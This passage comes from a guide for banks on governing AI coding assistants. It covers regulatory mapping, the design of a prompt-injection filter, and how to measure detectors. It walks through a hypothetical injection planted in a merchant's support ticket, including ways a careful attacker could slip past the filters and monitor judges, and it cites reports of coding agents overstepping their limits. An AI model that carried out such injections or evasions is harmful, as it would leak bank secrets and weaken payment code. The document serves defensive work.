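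Several other parts of the framework apply to prompt injection. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that cybersecurity controls may extend to secure development, and that a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tool access as part of its attack surface. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists prompt injection among the risks the OCC highlights, and lists adversarial and red-team testing among the ways to show that controls work.

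According to the same article, the OCC wants human oversight to be substantive. A reviewer may need the expertise, information and authority to reject an action, and a high volume of approvals can make the review ineffective. Editor agents are especially prone to this problem. A developer who has approved thirty harmless commands during one repair will probably not read the thirty-first carefully, so a log full of approvals is poor evidence of oversight.

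Suppliers can also change a product after the bank has approved it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that existing vendors may add AI functions, change the underlying model or introduce agents without a matching change to the contract. The framework raises the issues of how banks are notified of such changes and of AI incidents, and who is responsible for errors. For example, an update could turn a line-completion tool into an agent with terminal access, which the bank's original security review did not consider.

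#### Which risk tier a coding assistant belongs in

The OCC offers examiners an illustrative scale with four tiers. According to Jones Day, tier 4 is the lowest and covers uses that a person controls and that expose no customer or financial data, while tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or finances. Steptoe lists seven factors that inform the rating: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and provenance.

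The OCC writes that a simple agent that can initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. This example could lead a bank to rate its coding assistants too low if it treats them all as drafting tools. Line completion in a repository without customer data seems to fit tier 4. The editor agent, however, also runs commands on a machine that holds keys, so it is not limited to drafting. The review agent acts without approval in the payments repository, and the example bank would find it hard to defend rating it outside the top two tiers.

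The rating can also go out of date. Steptoe notes that a change in an agent's authority or access to data may alter its risk even if the model stays the same. Connecting a new tool server is such a change, so the bank should rate the agent again when it connects one.

### The Treasury-backed framework

In February 2026 the US Treasury announced the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023 for all industries. A partnership between public agencies and the financial industry drafted the new framework, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes it as one of six planned resources for banks.

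The framework contains 230 control objectives, or outcomes an organisation should achieve. A bank first completes a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) reports that 21 objectives apply at the first stage and all 230 at the last. The objectives follow NIST's four functions, with 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. A reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, which makes the framework more useful to an auditor than most guidance.

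An objective can be very general. Under GV-1.1.1, for instance, an organisation "identifies, monitors, and integrates applicable laws, regulations, contractual obligations, and sector requirements" into its AI policies. For adversarial testing, a bank should start under Measure, where NIST's sub-category 2.7 covers evaluating a system's security and resilience. Under that sub-category, NIST's separate generative AI profile recommends red-team testing against prompt injection. KPMG lists the profile among the framework's references.

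The questionnaire assesses the whole organisation, so a bank that thinks of AI mainly as chatbots and credit models could underrate itself by leaving out its developers' tools. KPMG's reference list includes SR 11-7, which the agencies replaced two months after the framework appeared, so a bank that copies the mapping into its own policy should update that entry.

### New York's regulation and its 2024 letter

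New York's Part 500 is a binding cybersecurity regulation for firms licensed or chartered by the state's Department of Financial Services. It generally does not cover national banks, though it may cover their affiliates. A covered firm must have written procedures for developing its own applications securely and for assessing software it buys. It must limit each account's access to what the user needs. At least once a year, a qualified tester must try to break into its systems from both inside and outside the network. Smaller firms are exempt from some of these duties. Senior officers must certify compliance each year or report where the firm fell short.

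Part 500 does not specifically mention coding agents, so the bank has to include them in the annual test through its risk assessment. It can use the route map to justify doing so. Without the map, a tester might probe the network and the customer website but never try an attack through a support ticket.

In October 2024 the department issued a letter about AI that explains how to apply Part 500 and adds no requirements. Most of the letter concerns criminals who use AI. American Banker's article on cyber operations quotes a warning that attackers can use AI to "conduct reconnaissance" before deploying malware. If a firm's staff use AI applications, the letter also advises the firm to consider monitoring for unusual queries that may be attempts to extract private information, and blocking queries that could expose such information to a public AI system. This is close to prompt filtering, but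 it concerns what employees send out, so a filter built only to that advice would let the merchant's email through.

State-chartered banks elsewhere can consult a newer AI framework, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued for state examiners in September 2026, according to Steptoe.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, so they cover coding assistants. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS takes compliance into account when it assesses an institution.

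The MAS guidelines take effect in two phases. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes the 2027 phase as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 phase as covering life-cycle controls and capability. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives the second date as 8 October.

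The inventory is part of the first phase. According to The Straits Times, it should record the systems and models in use, their approved uses and the people accountable for them. Institutions must also be able to assess the risk of each use, based on how autonomously the AI operates and the consequences if it performs poorly. Testing and monitoring come in the second phase. The Business Times lists cybersecurity, human oversight and change management among the controls MAS expects.

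Institutions remain accountable for AI that a third party develops or operates. Before adopting such a tool, they should consider how transparent it is and how they would handle unexpected behaviour from it. If they cannot bring the risk within their limits, they should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service. A bank whose developers all depend on one supplier's agent could comply only if those developers could still release an urgent payments fix without it.

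MAS accepts basic policies, such as a ban on entering client data, where poor AI performance is unlikely to do material harm. The Straits Times gives drafting emails and summarising meetings as examples of such low-risk uses. Line completion for an internal test tool might qualify, but an agent working in the payments repository almost certainly would not.

The November 2025 draft listed prompt injection among its risks, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). For practical detail, Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* cites two documents from March 2026: a MAS toolkit with case studies, and a handbook on generative AI guardrails published through the Association of Banks in Singapore. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents, so its expectations of coding agents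 could change before the second phase begins.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It covers a firm's information technology generally and requires firms to record, test and approve software changes under a controlled process. A supplementary regulation also requires source code reviews that use both static testing, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which observes the running program. These duties apply whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

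Firms must also run a testing programme that tests the systems supporting critical or important functions at least yearly. Firms selected by supervisors must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers' methods against live systems. Firms must keep a register of their supplier contracts, which must meet minimum terms. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, its contract must include audit rights and require the supplier to cooperate with threat-led tests.

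How far these requirements apply to a coding assistant depends on whether it supports a critical or important function. Under prompt injection, an assistant that is still working can change the payments code for an attacker. A bank could argue that its assistants do not support such a function because payments would continue if they all stopped working, but that would account only for outages. The review agent in particular is part of the pipeline that delivers the payments code, so the example bank should include it in the yearly tests and propose it as a route for the threat-led test.

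The EU's AI Act does not generally treat an internal coding assistant as high-risk. The financial uses it lists as high-risk include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. An assistant that helps write credit-scoring software would not normally be high-risk, although the scoring system itself may be. The assistant could become high-risk if the bank used the assistant's records to evaluate developers, because the Act also lists systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

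Khaleej Times reports that the European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October 2026 to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats, including better back-up and recovery. At supervisors' request, euro-zone banks were also mapping their own and their suppliers' use of AI so that they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said that significant gaps remained at some firms.

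UK authorities intend to work with the industry and do not plan new requirements, according to the same story. They are encouraging the largest banks to examine recovery systems that are entirely separate from their main technology. Existing rules on operational resilience and outsourcing apply to coding assistants as to other technology. The UK's guidance on model risk defines a model more broadly than the American agencies do, and includes systems that produce qualitative output as well as numbers. A British bank covered by the guidance therefore has a weaker case for leaving a coding assistant out of its model inventory.

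### From requirement to evidence

The table assumes that the example bank operates in each jurisdiction through a firm that the rule covers. "Direct" means that the rule's ordinary wording covers the assistant or its code. "Interpretation" means that the bank would have to argue that the rule covers them.

| Requirement or expectation | Force | Evidence the bank would keep | Link to coding assistants |
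|---|---|---|---|
| US information security standards: restrict access to customer data and test main controls | Binding | A list of what each agent's account can open, with test results | Interpretation |
| US examiner framework: a testable purpose and adversarial testing | Guide for examiners | A purpose statement for each agent, and a test result for each stated limit | Direct for agents in general; the choice of tests is interpretation |
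| US examiners' October questions: approval, audit and shutdown | Inquiry | Records of tool calls and approvals, and the timed result of a shutdown exercise | Interpretation, since the questions centre on cyber defence |
| Treasury-backed framework: security objectives | Voluntary | The completed questionnaire, the route map and red-team reports | Interpretation |
| New York's Part 500: secure development and yearly penetration tests | Binding | Development procedures that cover agent-written changes, and a test scope that names the agents | Direct for the code; interpretation for attacks on the agent |
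| New York's 2024 letter: block queries that expose private data | Guidance | Settings and logs of the outgoing prompt filter | Direct for public AI systems; interpretation for a privately hosted assistant |
| Singapore, from October 2027: inventory and risk assessment | Guidance | An entry for each agent with its model, approved uses and accountable person | Direct |
| Singapore, by October 2028: testing, cybersecurity and change management | Guidance | Test reports from before approval and after each significant change | Direct; the inclusion of prompt injection is interpretation |
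| DORA: code review and controlled changes | Binding | Scan results and a named approver for each change | Direct |
| DORA: yearly and threat-led testing | Binding | A written decision on whether each agent supports a critical function, and the resulting test plan | Interpretation |
| DORA: supplier register and contracts | Binding | A register entry and the signed contract terms | Direct; the extra terms depend on the same decision about critical functions |
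| AI Act: high-risk classification | Binding | A short legal note, and a rule against using assistant logs to rate developers | Interpretation |

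## Building the prompt filter

The example bank's prompt filter needs checks at three points. The first covers text leaving the bank, as New York's 2024 letter suggests, and searches it for secrets, customer data and restricted code. The second examines content entering the model's context, such as tickets, files and tool results. The third examines the action the model proposes before the agent's software carries it out.

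Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for companies that build their own agents, divides the loop slightly differently. It can check the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. A bank that switched on only the input check would check the developer's request about failed transfers but not the ticket, which arrives as a tool response.

### Secrets, customer data and restricted code

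If the supplier hosts the model, a password in an open file leaves the bank with the rest of the context, even without an attack.

Many secrets have a recognisable format. Cloud providers often begin their keys with a fixed prefix, and a payment card number contains a check digit that lets software reject nine out of ten random strings of digits. Passwords that people choose have no fixed format, so filters look for a value next to a name like "password", or for strings that seem unusually random. The randomness test also flags harmless strings, such as the commit hashes common in repositories.

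Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, has two modes for detecting sensitive data, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. The basic mode detects six types of data, including card numbers, US social security numbers and Google's own cloud keys, but can only report them. The advanced mode accepts the bank's own definitions and can replace what it finds. A bank outside the United States would need the advanced mode, since the basic list is mainly American.

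Replacing a secret with a placeholder usually disrupts a developer less than blocking the request. The same value should always get the same placeholder, so that the model can still track it through the code. But if the agent rewrites the file, it may save the placeholder over the real value. To prevent this, the filter has to restore the original value in the model's response or keep the agent from editing that file.

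Restricted code has no fixed pattern that a filter can search for, so a rule based on location works better. The bank decides which repositories each supplier may receive and stops the agent from opening the rest. As a second check, it can store fingerprints of short passages from restricted files and compare outgoing text against them. The comparison catches copied passages but not a model's summary of how the fraud rules work.

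### Preparing incoming text

The first of the filter's several stages should label each piece of incoming text with its source. The software that fetches a ticket can record which system supplied it and can often identify who wrote it. Later checks lose that information if they receive all the text as one unlabeled block. With the labels, the bank can apply stricter checks to a merchant's email than to a file that two colleagues reviewed.

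Microsoft also uses a document's origin to influence the model itself. Its Spotlighting option converts outside documents to Base64, which represents data as plain letters and digits, so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's request. The conversion lengthens the text and can push a large document past the model's input limit. Spotlighting is not yet available for Foundry's agents.

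The next stage is normalisation, which turns disguised text into a standard form. An attacker can split a word with invisible characters, write in white on a white page, or encode a sentence in Base64. The filter removes the invisible characters, extracts the hidden text and decodes what it can. This stage matters more with products such as Model Armor, which doesn't decode Base64, hexadecimal or URL encoding. Without it, an encoded instruction would reach Model Armor's classifier as gibberish.

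Normalisation can damage text and code. Some written languages and many emoji need invisible characters, and changing the spacing in a Python program can change what it does. The filter should therefore inspect a normalised copy of a source file and leave the original unchanged. If the original contains hidden text, the filter should report it, because the model will still receive it.

Pattern rules then search for fixed signs, such as a phrase telling the model to disregard its instructions, a command that downloads and runs a program, or a link to an unknown address. The rules are fast, and a developer can see exactly why one matched. They detect keys and addresses well but are poor at detecting intent. Maloyan and Namiot point out that no finite list of patterns can cover the endless ways of phrasing an injection.

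### Training a classifier

A classifier handles wording that the filter's rules don't cover. It is a model, usually a small one, that scores how likely each piece of text is to be an attack. Its developers train it on examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. For each example, the classifier produces a probability that the text is an attack, and the training program computes a penalty, typically the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. For a real attack, the penalty is about 0.1 if the classifier gives a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty and repeats this across all the examples. The bank then chooses a threshold, the score at which the filter acts.

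LlamaFirewall, an open-source filter that Meta also runs in production, is unusually well documented. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes its classifier, PromptGuard 2, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both small enough to run on the bank's own machines. Meta trained them on ordinary web text, prompts and instructions, and on collected attacks, synthetic attacks and material from red-team tests of earlier versions. It also added a training penalty meant to reduce false alarms on harmless text unlike the training data.

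The first PromptGuard was designed to flag any text that might divert a model from its task. It had no information about that task and flagged too much harmless text, so Meta narrowed the new version to explicit jailbreaking techniques. On Meta's private English test set, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the larger new model detected 97.5% of jailbreaks, up from 21.2% for the first version. These results don't cover text like the merchant's polite paragraph, which is not a jailbreak.

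### Asking a second model about the action

A polite injection becomes easier to recognise once the agent proposes an action based on it, because the bank can compare that action with the developer's request. A second language model, called a model judge, makes this comparison and takes no part in the task itself.

LlamaFirewall's judge, AlignmentCheck, receives the user's original request, a record of the agent's earlier steps and the action the agent has just chosen. It uses a fixed prompt with worked examples to decide whether the action serves a goal other than the user's. The judge returns an observation, its reasoning and a verdict of true or false. To prevent harm, the agent's software has to wait for the verdict before it carries out the action.

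The judge is prompted to accept doubtful cases, as well as actions that are related to the request but do not directly serve it. This reduces false alarms, since real tasks involve indirect steps, but also helps an attacker whose goal resembles the user's.

In one of Meta's test cases, an agent was buying Halloween costumes when a search result included an instruction to start over and list some saved apartments. The agent treated this as a new request from its user. Chennabasappa and colleagues gave the case to six Llama models of different sizes. All six flagged it, but the smallest gave a bad reason, citing the search for product numbers without mentioning the apartments. In the wider tests, small models also flagged so many harmless actions that the agents completed far fewer tasks. A bank should therefore expect to pay for a large model.

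An attacker can also target the judge with planted text. Meta reduces this risk by withholding tool results from the judge and running PromptGuard over the text the judge does receive. Some risk remains because the agent may repeat planted text in its own reasoning, which the judge reads.

### What Meta's tests found in 2025

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two components on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 realistic tasks. They ran the filters over recorded runs by ten models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Some of the runs included an attack that planted an instruction in a tool's output, and others did not.

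| Filter | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86 million parameters) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, with Llama 4 Maverick as judge | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The combination stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had worked. It also stopped the agents from completing roughly one in ten of the harmless tasks they had completed before, and the judge caused nearly all of these failures. A bank might accept this failure rate for an agent in the payments repository but not for one that writes internal test tools.

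The results are probably better than a bank would get. A flag anywhere in a recording counted as a successful defence, even though a live filter would have to act before any damage was done. AgentDojo's tasks involve areas like email, travel and personal banking, not software development. All the attacks followed one template, and nobody revised them to get past the filters. Meta's test of the judge was more varied, with 600 scenarios set in smartphone-style apps. In that test, Llama 4 Maverick caught over 83% of attacks and flagged 2.5% of harmless runs.

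The judge also adds delay. In one published recording, two of its checks took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds. At those speeds, a repair with a dozen actions would take an extra ten to eighteen seconds, which few developers would notice in a task that runs for minutes.

### Pass, strip, block, ask or log

After these checks, the filter normally passes the text or action on. It can also strip out suspicious text and replace it with a notice. This works well for a ticket, because the rest of the bug report is still useful, but badly for source code, because an agent may go on to edit a file with missing code. For source files, the filter can block the whole file or ask the developer. It should ask rarely, and each question should show who wrote the text and what the agent is about to do.

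Google Cloud recommends only logging violations at first, then switching to blocking after the customer has studied the results. Microsoft has a similar option, called annotating, for models. For Foundry agents, however, the only choice is to annotate and block, so a bank would have to look for false alarms in a test environment before developers depended on the agent. Model Armor supplies only a verdict, and the software that called it must do the blocking. If the bank doesn't program this step, violations will be logged but not blocked.

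The log also needs protection, because a thief could use any passwords it contains. Model Armor discards the text it has analysed unless the customer turns on logging, which may record snippets of it. It is safer to log the source, the rule that matched, the verdict and a fingerprint of the text, and to keep full copies only for the security team.

### Why code is harder to filter than chat

A line telling the reader to download a program and run it as administrator looks suspicious in an ordinary chat, but in a repository it is probably part of the installation guide. Build scripts consist almost entirely of commands, and comments are full of instructions to other programmers. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are even harder to classify, because legitimate and planted ones both contain instructions. For these, the filter has to rely on who wrote the file, whether the bank reviewed it,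 and whether it has changed since.

A bank's security repositories contain real attack strings, including the prompt filter's test cases, and scanning them can cause false alarms. To reduce false alarms in general, Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning. At the example bank, the exemption should cover only specific files that have passed review. If it covered a whole repository, anyone who could propose a change there could get an attack past the scan.

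Long files cause a different problem because they have to be split into passages for scanning. Meta timed its classifier on passages of 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters of English. At that size, a source file of 120,000 characters becomes about sixty passages. The passages need to overlap because an instruction cut in two may look harmless in both halves. Each additional passage also adds another chance of a false alarm. To avoid rescanning every passage at every turn, the filter can store a fingerprint of each one it has checked and scan only those that are new or changed.

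Line completion leaves almost no time for filtering, because a suggestion is useless once the developer has typed past it. On a data-centre graphics processor, PromptGuard's larger version took 92.4 milliseconds per passage and the smaller one took 19.3, but the smaller version is less accurate, particularly in languages other than English. It is better to scan a file when the developer opens it and reuse the result for each keystroke. Line completion doesn't need a model judge because it proposes no action.

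### Microsoft's and Google's filters

Banks can buy many of these checks. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor both detect prompt injections, but they differ in ways that affect code.

| | Prompt Shields | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Jailbreaks by the user; instructions hidden in documents | Injections and jailbreaks, sensitive data, malicious links, harmful content |
| Text it examines | User input and tool responses | Prompts and responses, each on its own |
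| Size limit for injection checks | 10,000 characters per prompt, plus up to five documents totalling 10,000 | 65,536 tokens, about 262,000 characters |
| Encoded text | Encoding tricks are among the attacks it targets | Does not decode it |
| Sensitivity | Detected or not detected | Three confidence levels |

The Prompt Shields limits come from Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* (about 2024). TrueFoundry, which sells software that connects companies to AI models, gives the same limit of 10,000 characters per request and warns that longer prompts fail unless the customer splits them. At that limit, the 120,000-character file would take at least twelve requests. Model Armor could check it in one, after a limit increase dated 25 August 2026 in Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*.

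According to Google Cloud, when text exceeds Model Armor's limit, the filter skips the check and reports that it did so. It also skips files over 4 MB. The bank's software must treat "skipped" differently from "no match found", or an attacker could get a prompt injection past the filter by padding the file.

Microsoft also sells a model judge, called Task Adherence. It takes the list of available tools and the conversation so far, and returns a warning with a reason if a planned tool call doesn't fit the request. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks how much data he has used and the assistant prepares to change his subscription. Unlike Meta's judge, Task Adherence accepts tool results as input, which gives it more information but also exposes it to planted text. Its input limit is 100,000 characters, which a long coding session can easily exceed. Microsoft may also process the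 data in US or EU regions other than the one the customer chose, so a bank with rules about data location should check that this complies with them before sending any code.

Neither Google Cloud's overview of Model Armor nor Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* gives a detection rate. Microsoft warns that Prompt Shields may miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts, and advises customers to add other checks. Both products also change over time. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* records an update on 18 September 2026 that changed injection detection in response to reported false positives. The bank should test again after such an update, since a change that reduces false positives could also let more attacks through.

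The insurer AXA is among the financial firms that use Prompt Shields. Microsoft says it protects AXA's internal assistant against jailbreaks. Protecting an assistant this way is simpler than checking the files and tool results that a coding agent collects.

### Fitting a filter around a supplier's assistant

Most banks use a coding agent that someone else built. Microsoft Foundry's guardrails for agents cover only those that a customer builds in Foundry Agent Service, so they would not protect a developer who uses Claude Code or Cursor. The bank has to place its own filter where text enters or leaves the supplier's product, and there are three practical places to do this.

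A network gateway between the agent and the model service can inspect every request and response on that connection, which makes it the natural place to remove secrets. It cannot inspect what a command does after the agent runs it, or text that the supplier adds on its own servers, such as web search results. If the whole agent runs in the supplier's cloud, its exchanges with the model never pass through the bank's gateway. The bank also has to block other connections to model services, because an attacker who changes the agent's settings could route its requests around the gateway, as in the attack on Claude Code.

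Gateway products also have limits. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* states that Kong's gateway checks one message at a time and loses accuracy when it combines several. When an answer is streamed word by word, unsafe text may appear briefly before the gateway cuts it off. Bifrost, a competing gateway, holds the answer until it is complete and then checks it, so the developer has to wait. TrueFoundry's gateway applies Prompt Shields only to requests, so the model's proposed action would need another check.

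Hooks are a second place to run the filter. The Miasma worm abused them, but a bank can use them to run its own check before each tool call and after each result. A hook can stop a terminal command before it starts, which a gateway can do only by altering the model's response. However, a hook may not cover instruction files that load at the start of a session, and it checks only the command that launches a script, not the steps inside it. Products differ in whether a hook can change a tool's result or only report on it. Hooks also run on the developer's machine, so the bank must store their settings where neither the agent nor a repository can edit them.

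A proxy for tool servers passes messages between the agent and its MCP servers. It can examine tool descriptions, requests and results, and can often identify the source system well enough to attach a reliable origin label. It can't examine calls to the agent's built-in tools, which usually include the terminal and the file reader, or anything the developer pastes in. TrueFoundry, which sells tool-call checking, rightly argues that each call should be checked separately, because a chain of five calls gives five chances to leak a secret.

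The example bank would use all three for the editor agent. The review agent runs on a pipeline the bank controls, so the bank can build the checks into the pipeline job instead of running them on developers' laptops.

### The merchant's ticket, stage by stage

Suppose the paragraph in the merchant's email contains invisible characters and an encoded web address. The developer's agent fetches the ticket to fix the transfers that fail when their reference field is empty.

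1. The tool-server proxy labels the email as an outsider's text, because the support mailbox created the ticket. Comments from bank staff get a different label.
2. Normalisation removes the invisible characters and decodes the address, which points outside the bank. Marketing emails also use invisible characters, so the proxy records them and continues.
3. A pattern rule matches the address. Merchants often include links to their own sites, so the rule adds a warning and doesn't block the ticket.
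4. The classifier gives the paragraph a low score. The wording is courteous and asks for configuration values as if they would help to diagnose the fault.
5. The bank's policy combines the results. An outside author, hidden characters and an encoded address are together enough to strip the paragraph, leave a notice and alert the security team. The agent receives the genuine bug report and repairs the fault.

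A more careful attacker would write the paragraph in plain text with an ordinary link. Only the pattern rule would match, and the whole ticket would enter the context. The agent might then propose opening a configuration file. The model judge would probably allow it, because a setting could explain why an overnight run fails. The gateway replaces the passwords in the file with placeholders before the contents reach the model.

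The agent could still send the passwords out by proposing a command that uploads the file by name. The agent's software would then send the original file from the laptop. A search for secrets in the command would find none, because the command contains only the file name. The bank therefore depends on a hook that passes the command to the model judge before it runs. Sending a file to a merchant's website has nothing to do with repairing an empty reference field, so the judge has a good chance of flagging the command. If it does, the hook blocks the command and logs the ticket number, so the security team can look for the same paragraph in other tickets.

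The filter would be less likely to catch the paragraph if it asked the agent to skip a validation check whenever the reference field is empty. The agent would edit the right file for an apparently good reason, no secret would leave the bank, and the edit would fit the request when the judge compared them. Only reviewing the resulting code would be likely to catch the change.

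## Measuring what the filter misses and setting its threshold

The example bank's filter caught the clumsy version of the merchant's paragraph and would probably pass a polite one. To find out how often each happens, the bank needs to count attacks flagged, attacks passed, harmless items flagged and harmless items passed.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

- Detection rate = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks
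- False-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items
- Precision = attacks flagged ÷ all items flagged

Research papers usually report the first two. Precision matters most to the people who read the alerts, and no supplier can provide it, because it depends on how common attacks are in the bank's own traffic. If p is the share of items that are malicious, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then:

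precision = pD ÷ (pD + (1 − p)F)

When p is tiny, nearly every flagged item is harmless unless F is tiny too.

Raising the classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Only a better classifier, or more information about each item, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the developer (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's tests, the classifier's first stage had a false-positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls, and the full pipeline reduced it to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the full pipeline missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

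These rates are per action, so the chance of a false alarm grows over a session. If errors are independent, a harmless repair with a dozen actions has about a two in three chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 8.5%, and about a one in twenty chance at 0.4%. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

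BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of the same feature with much worse results. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Both figures could be right, since Anthropic's 17% came from real incidents and BestHub's 81% from purpose-built scenarios, but neither is a reliable guide to what a bank should expect from its own traffic.

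### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose the example bank's assistants read 500,000 items a day, 5 of which are malicious. The table compares two thresholds, using invented rates and assuming that a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Attacks caught per day | 4.5 | 3 |
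| Attacks missed per day | 0.5 | 2 |
| False alarms per day | about 2,500 | about 50 |
| Precision | about 0.18% | about 5.7% |
| Reviewers' time per day | 209 hours | 4.4 hours |

The looser threshold catches 90% of attacks and flags only one harmless item in 200, but the bank would need 26 people working full time to review the alerts, and only about one alert in 557 would be real. With the stricter threshold, one person could review each day's alerts in little more than half a day, and about one in 18 would be real. However, two attacks a day would get through instead of one every two days.

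Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless alerts for each real one may also stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most of those requests probably deserved approval, so the 3% doesn't prove inattention, but Anthropic says it built auto mode partly because of this kind of fatigue.

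The invented attack rate may well be too high. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for text that human readers can't see but agents receive. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. At that rate the example bank would see roughly one attack a week, and the looser threshold would raise about 18,000 false alarms for each attack it caught.

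The count leaves out attacks in visible text, source code and instruction files, so the true rate on GitHub is higher. Attackers aimed 44% of the attacks at repositories belonging to six prominent technology companies, so a bank's payments software might also attract more attacks than the average project.

Nakibly and Babo's own screening produced many false alarms. They used two language models in turn to screen the hidden text, then removed passages that came from projects' own templates. Manual review confirmed 32 of the 1,019 remaining items that the second model had labelled as attacks. Another 11 real attacks had a different label. Keyword matching had the same problem in a separate trial, where 116 of 123 hits were false. Many of these were ordinary English phrases or came from developers quoting and testing prompt injections, which is common on a site for programmers.

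### Why fixed attack sets overstate protection

False alarms are fairly easy to measure because almost all of the text the bank reads is harmless, so an ordinary day's traffic gives a good estimate. Missed attacks are harder to measure because they trigger no alert. If one item in 100,000 is malicious, a reviewer who checks a thousand unflagged items will almost certainly find no attacks. The test therefore needs a set of known attacks, which most evaluations take from a published collection.

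Such collections can make a detector look better than it is. Its developers may have trained it on the same or similar examples, and whoever wrote the attacks wasn't trying to beat that detector.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect of training data by testing fifteen detectors on three collections, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless items. PIGuard, an open detector, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted text. It caught 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which Meta also used to test LlamaFirewall. PIGuard's published training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA examples.

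Meta's larger PromptGuard 2 caught nearly all the jailbreaks in Meta's own test, but 69.4% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 10.4% of those in BIPIA. Horizon-Labs did best on AgentDojo, catching 82.2%. Its developers had trained it on text resembling what agents read, and Liu found no overlap between the test attacks and the training sources he checked. He treats these rates as upper limits because all the attacks were fixed.

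Even his 1% false-positive rate, a common standard in research, would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day at the example bank.

Few evaluations cover source code, and those from 2026 are mostly discouraging. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long inputs, including a code-review task. On that task, two detectors flagged nothing and two flagged everything. PromptGuard 2 flagged 73% of the harmless inputs, although Liu had found almost no false alarms on short tool results. Input length may explain the difference. The best detector, PIShield, raised no false alarms on code review and missed 13% of attacks, but it missed 85% of attacks when the task was summarising emails.

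Filters can also flag ordinary project files by mistake. Liu found that PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless passages from README files, which describe a project to its users. The figure fell to 5.6% once he removed the formatting code.

*CodeSentinel* (2026) presents a detector built for source code. Its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.82 but fell to 0.74 under an attack aimed at how the detector selects suspicious code. An F1 score is hard to apply to a bank because it depends on the share of attacks in the test set, which is usually far higher than in real traffic.

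Instruction files may be the hardest case. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on its own attacks, which were optimised for such files. The detectors either missed most of the attacks or had high false-positive rates.

### Attacks revised to beat the defence

A real attacker who fails can change the text and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) let its test attackers revise and retry too, against twelve published defences for prompt injection and jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

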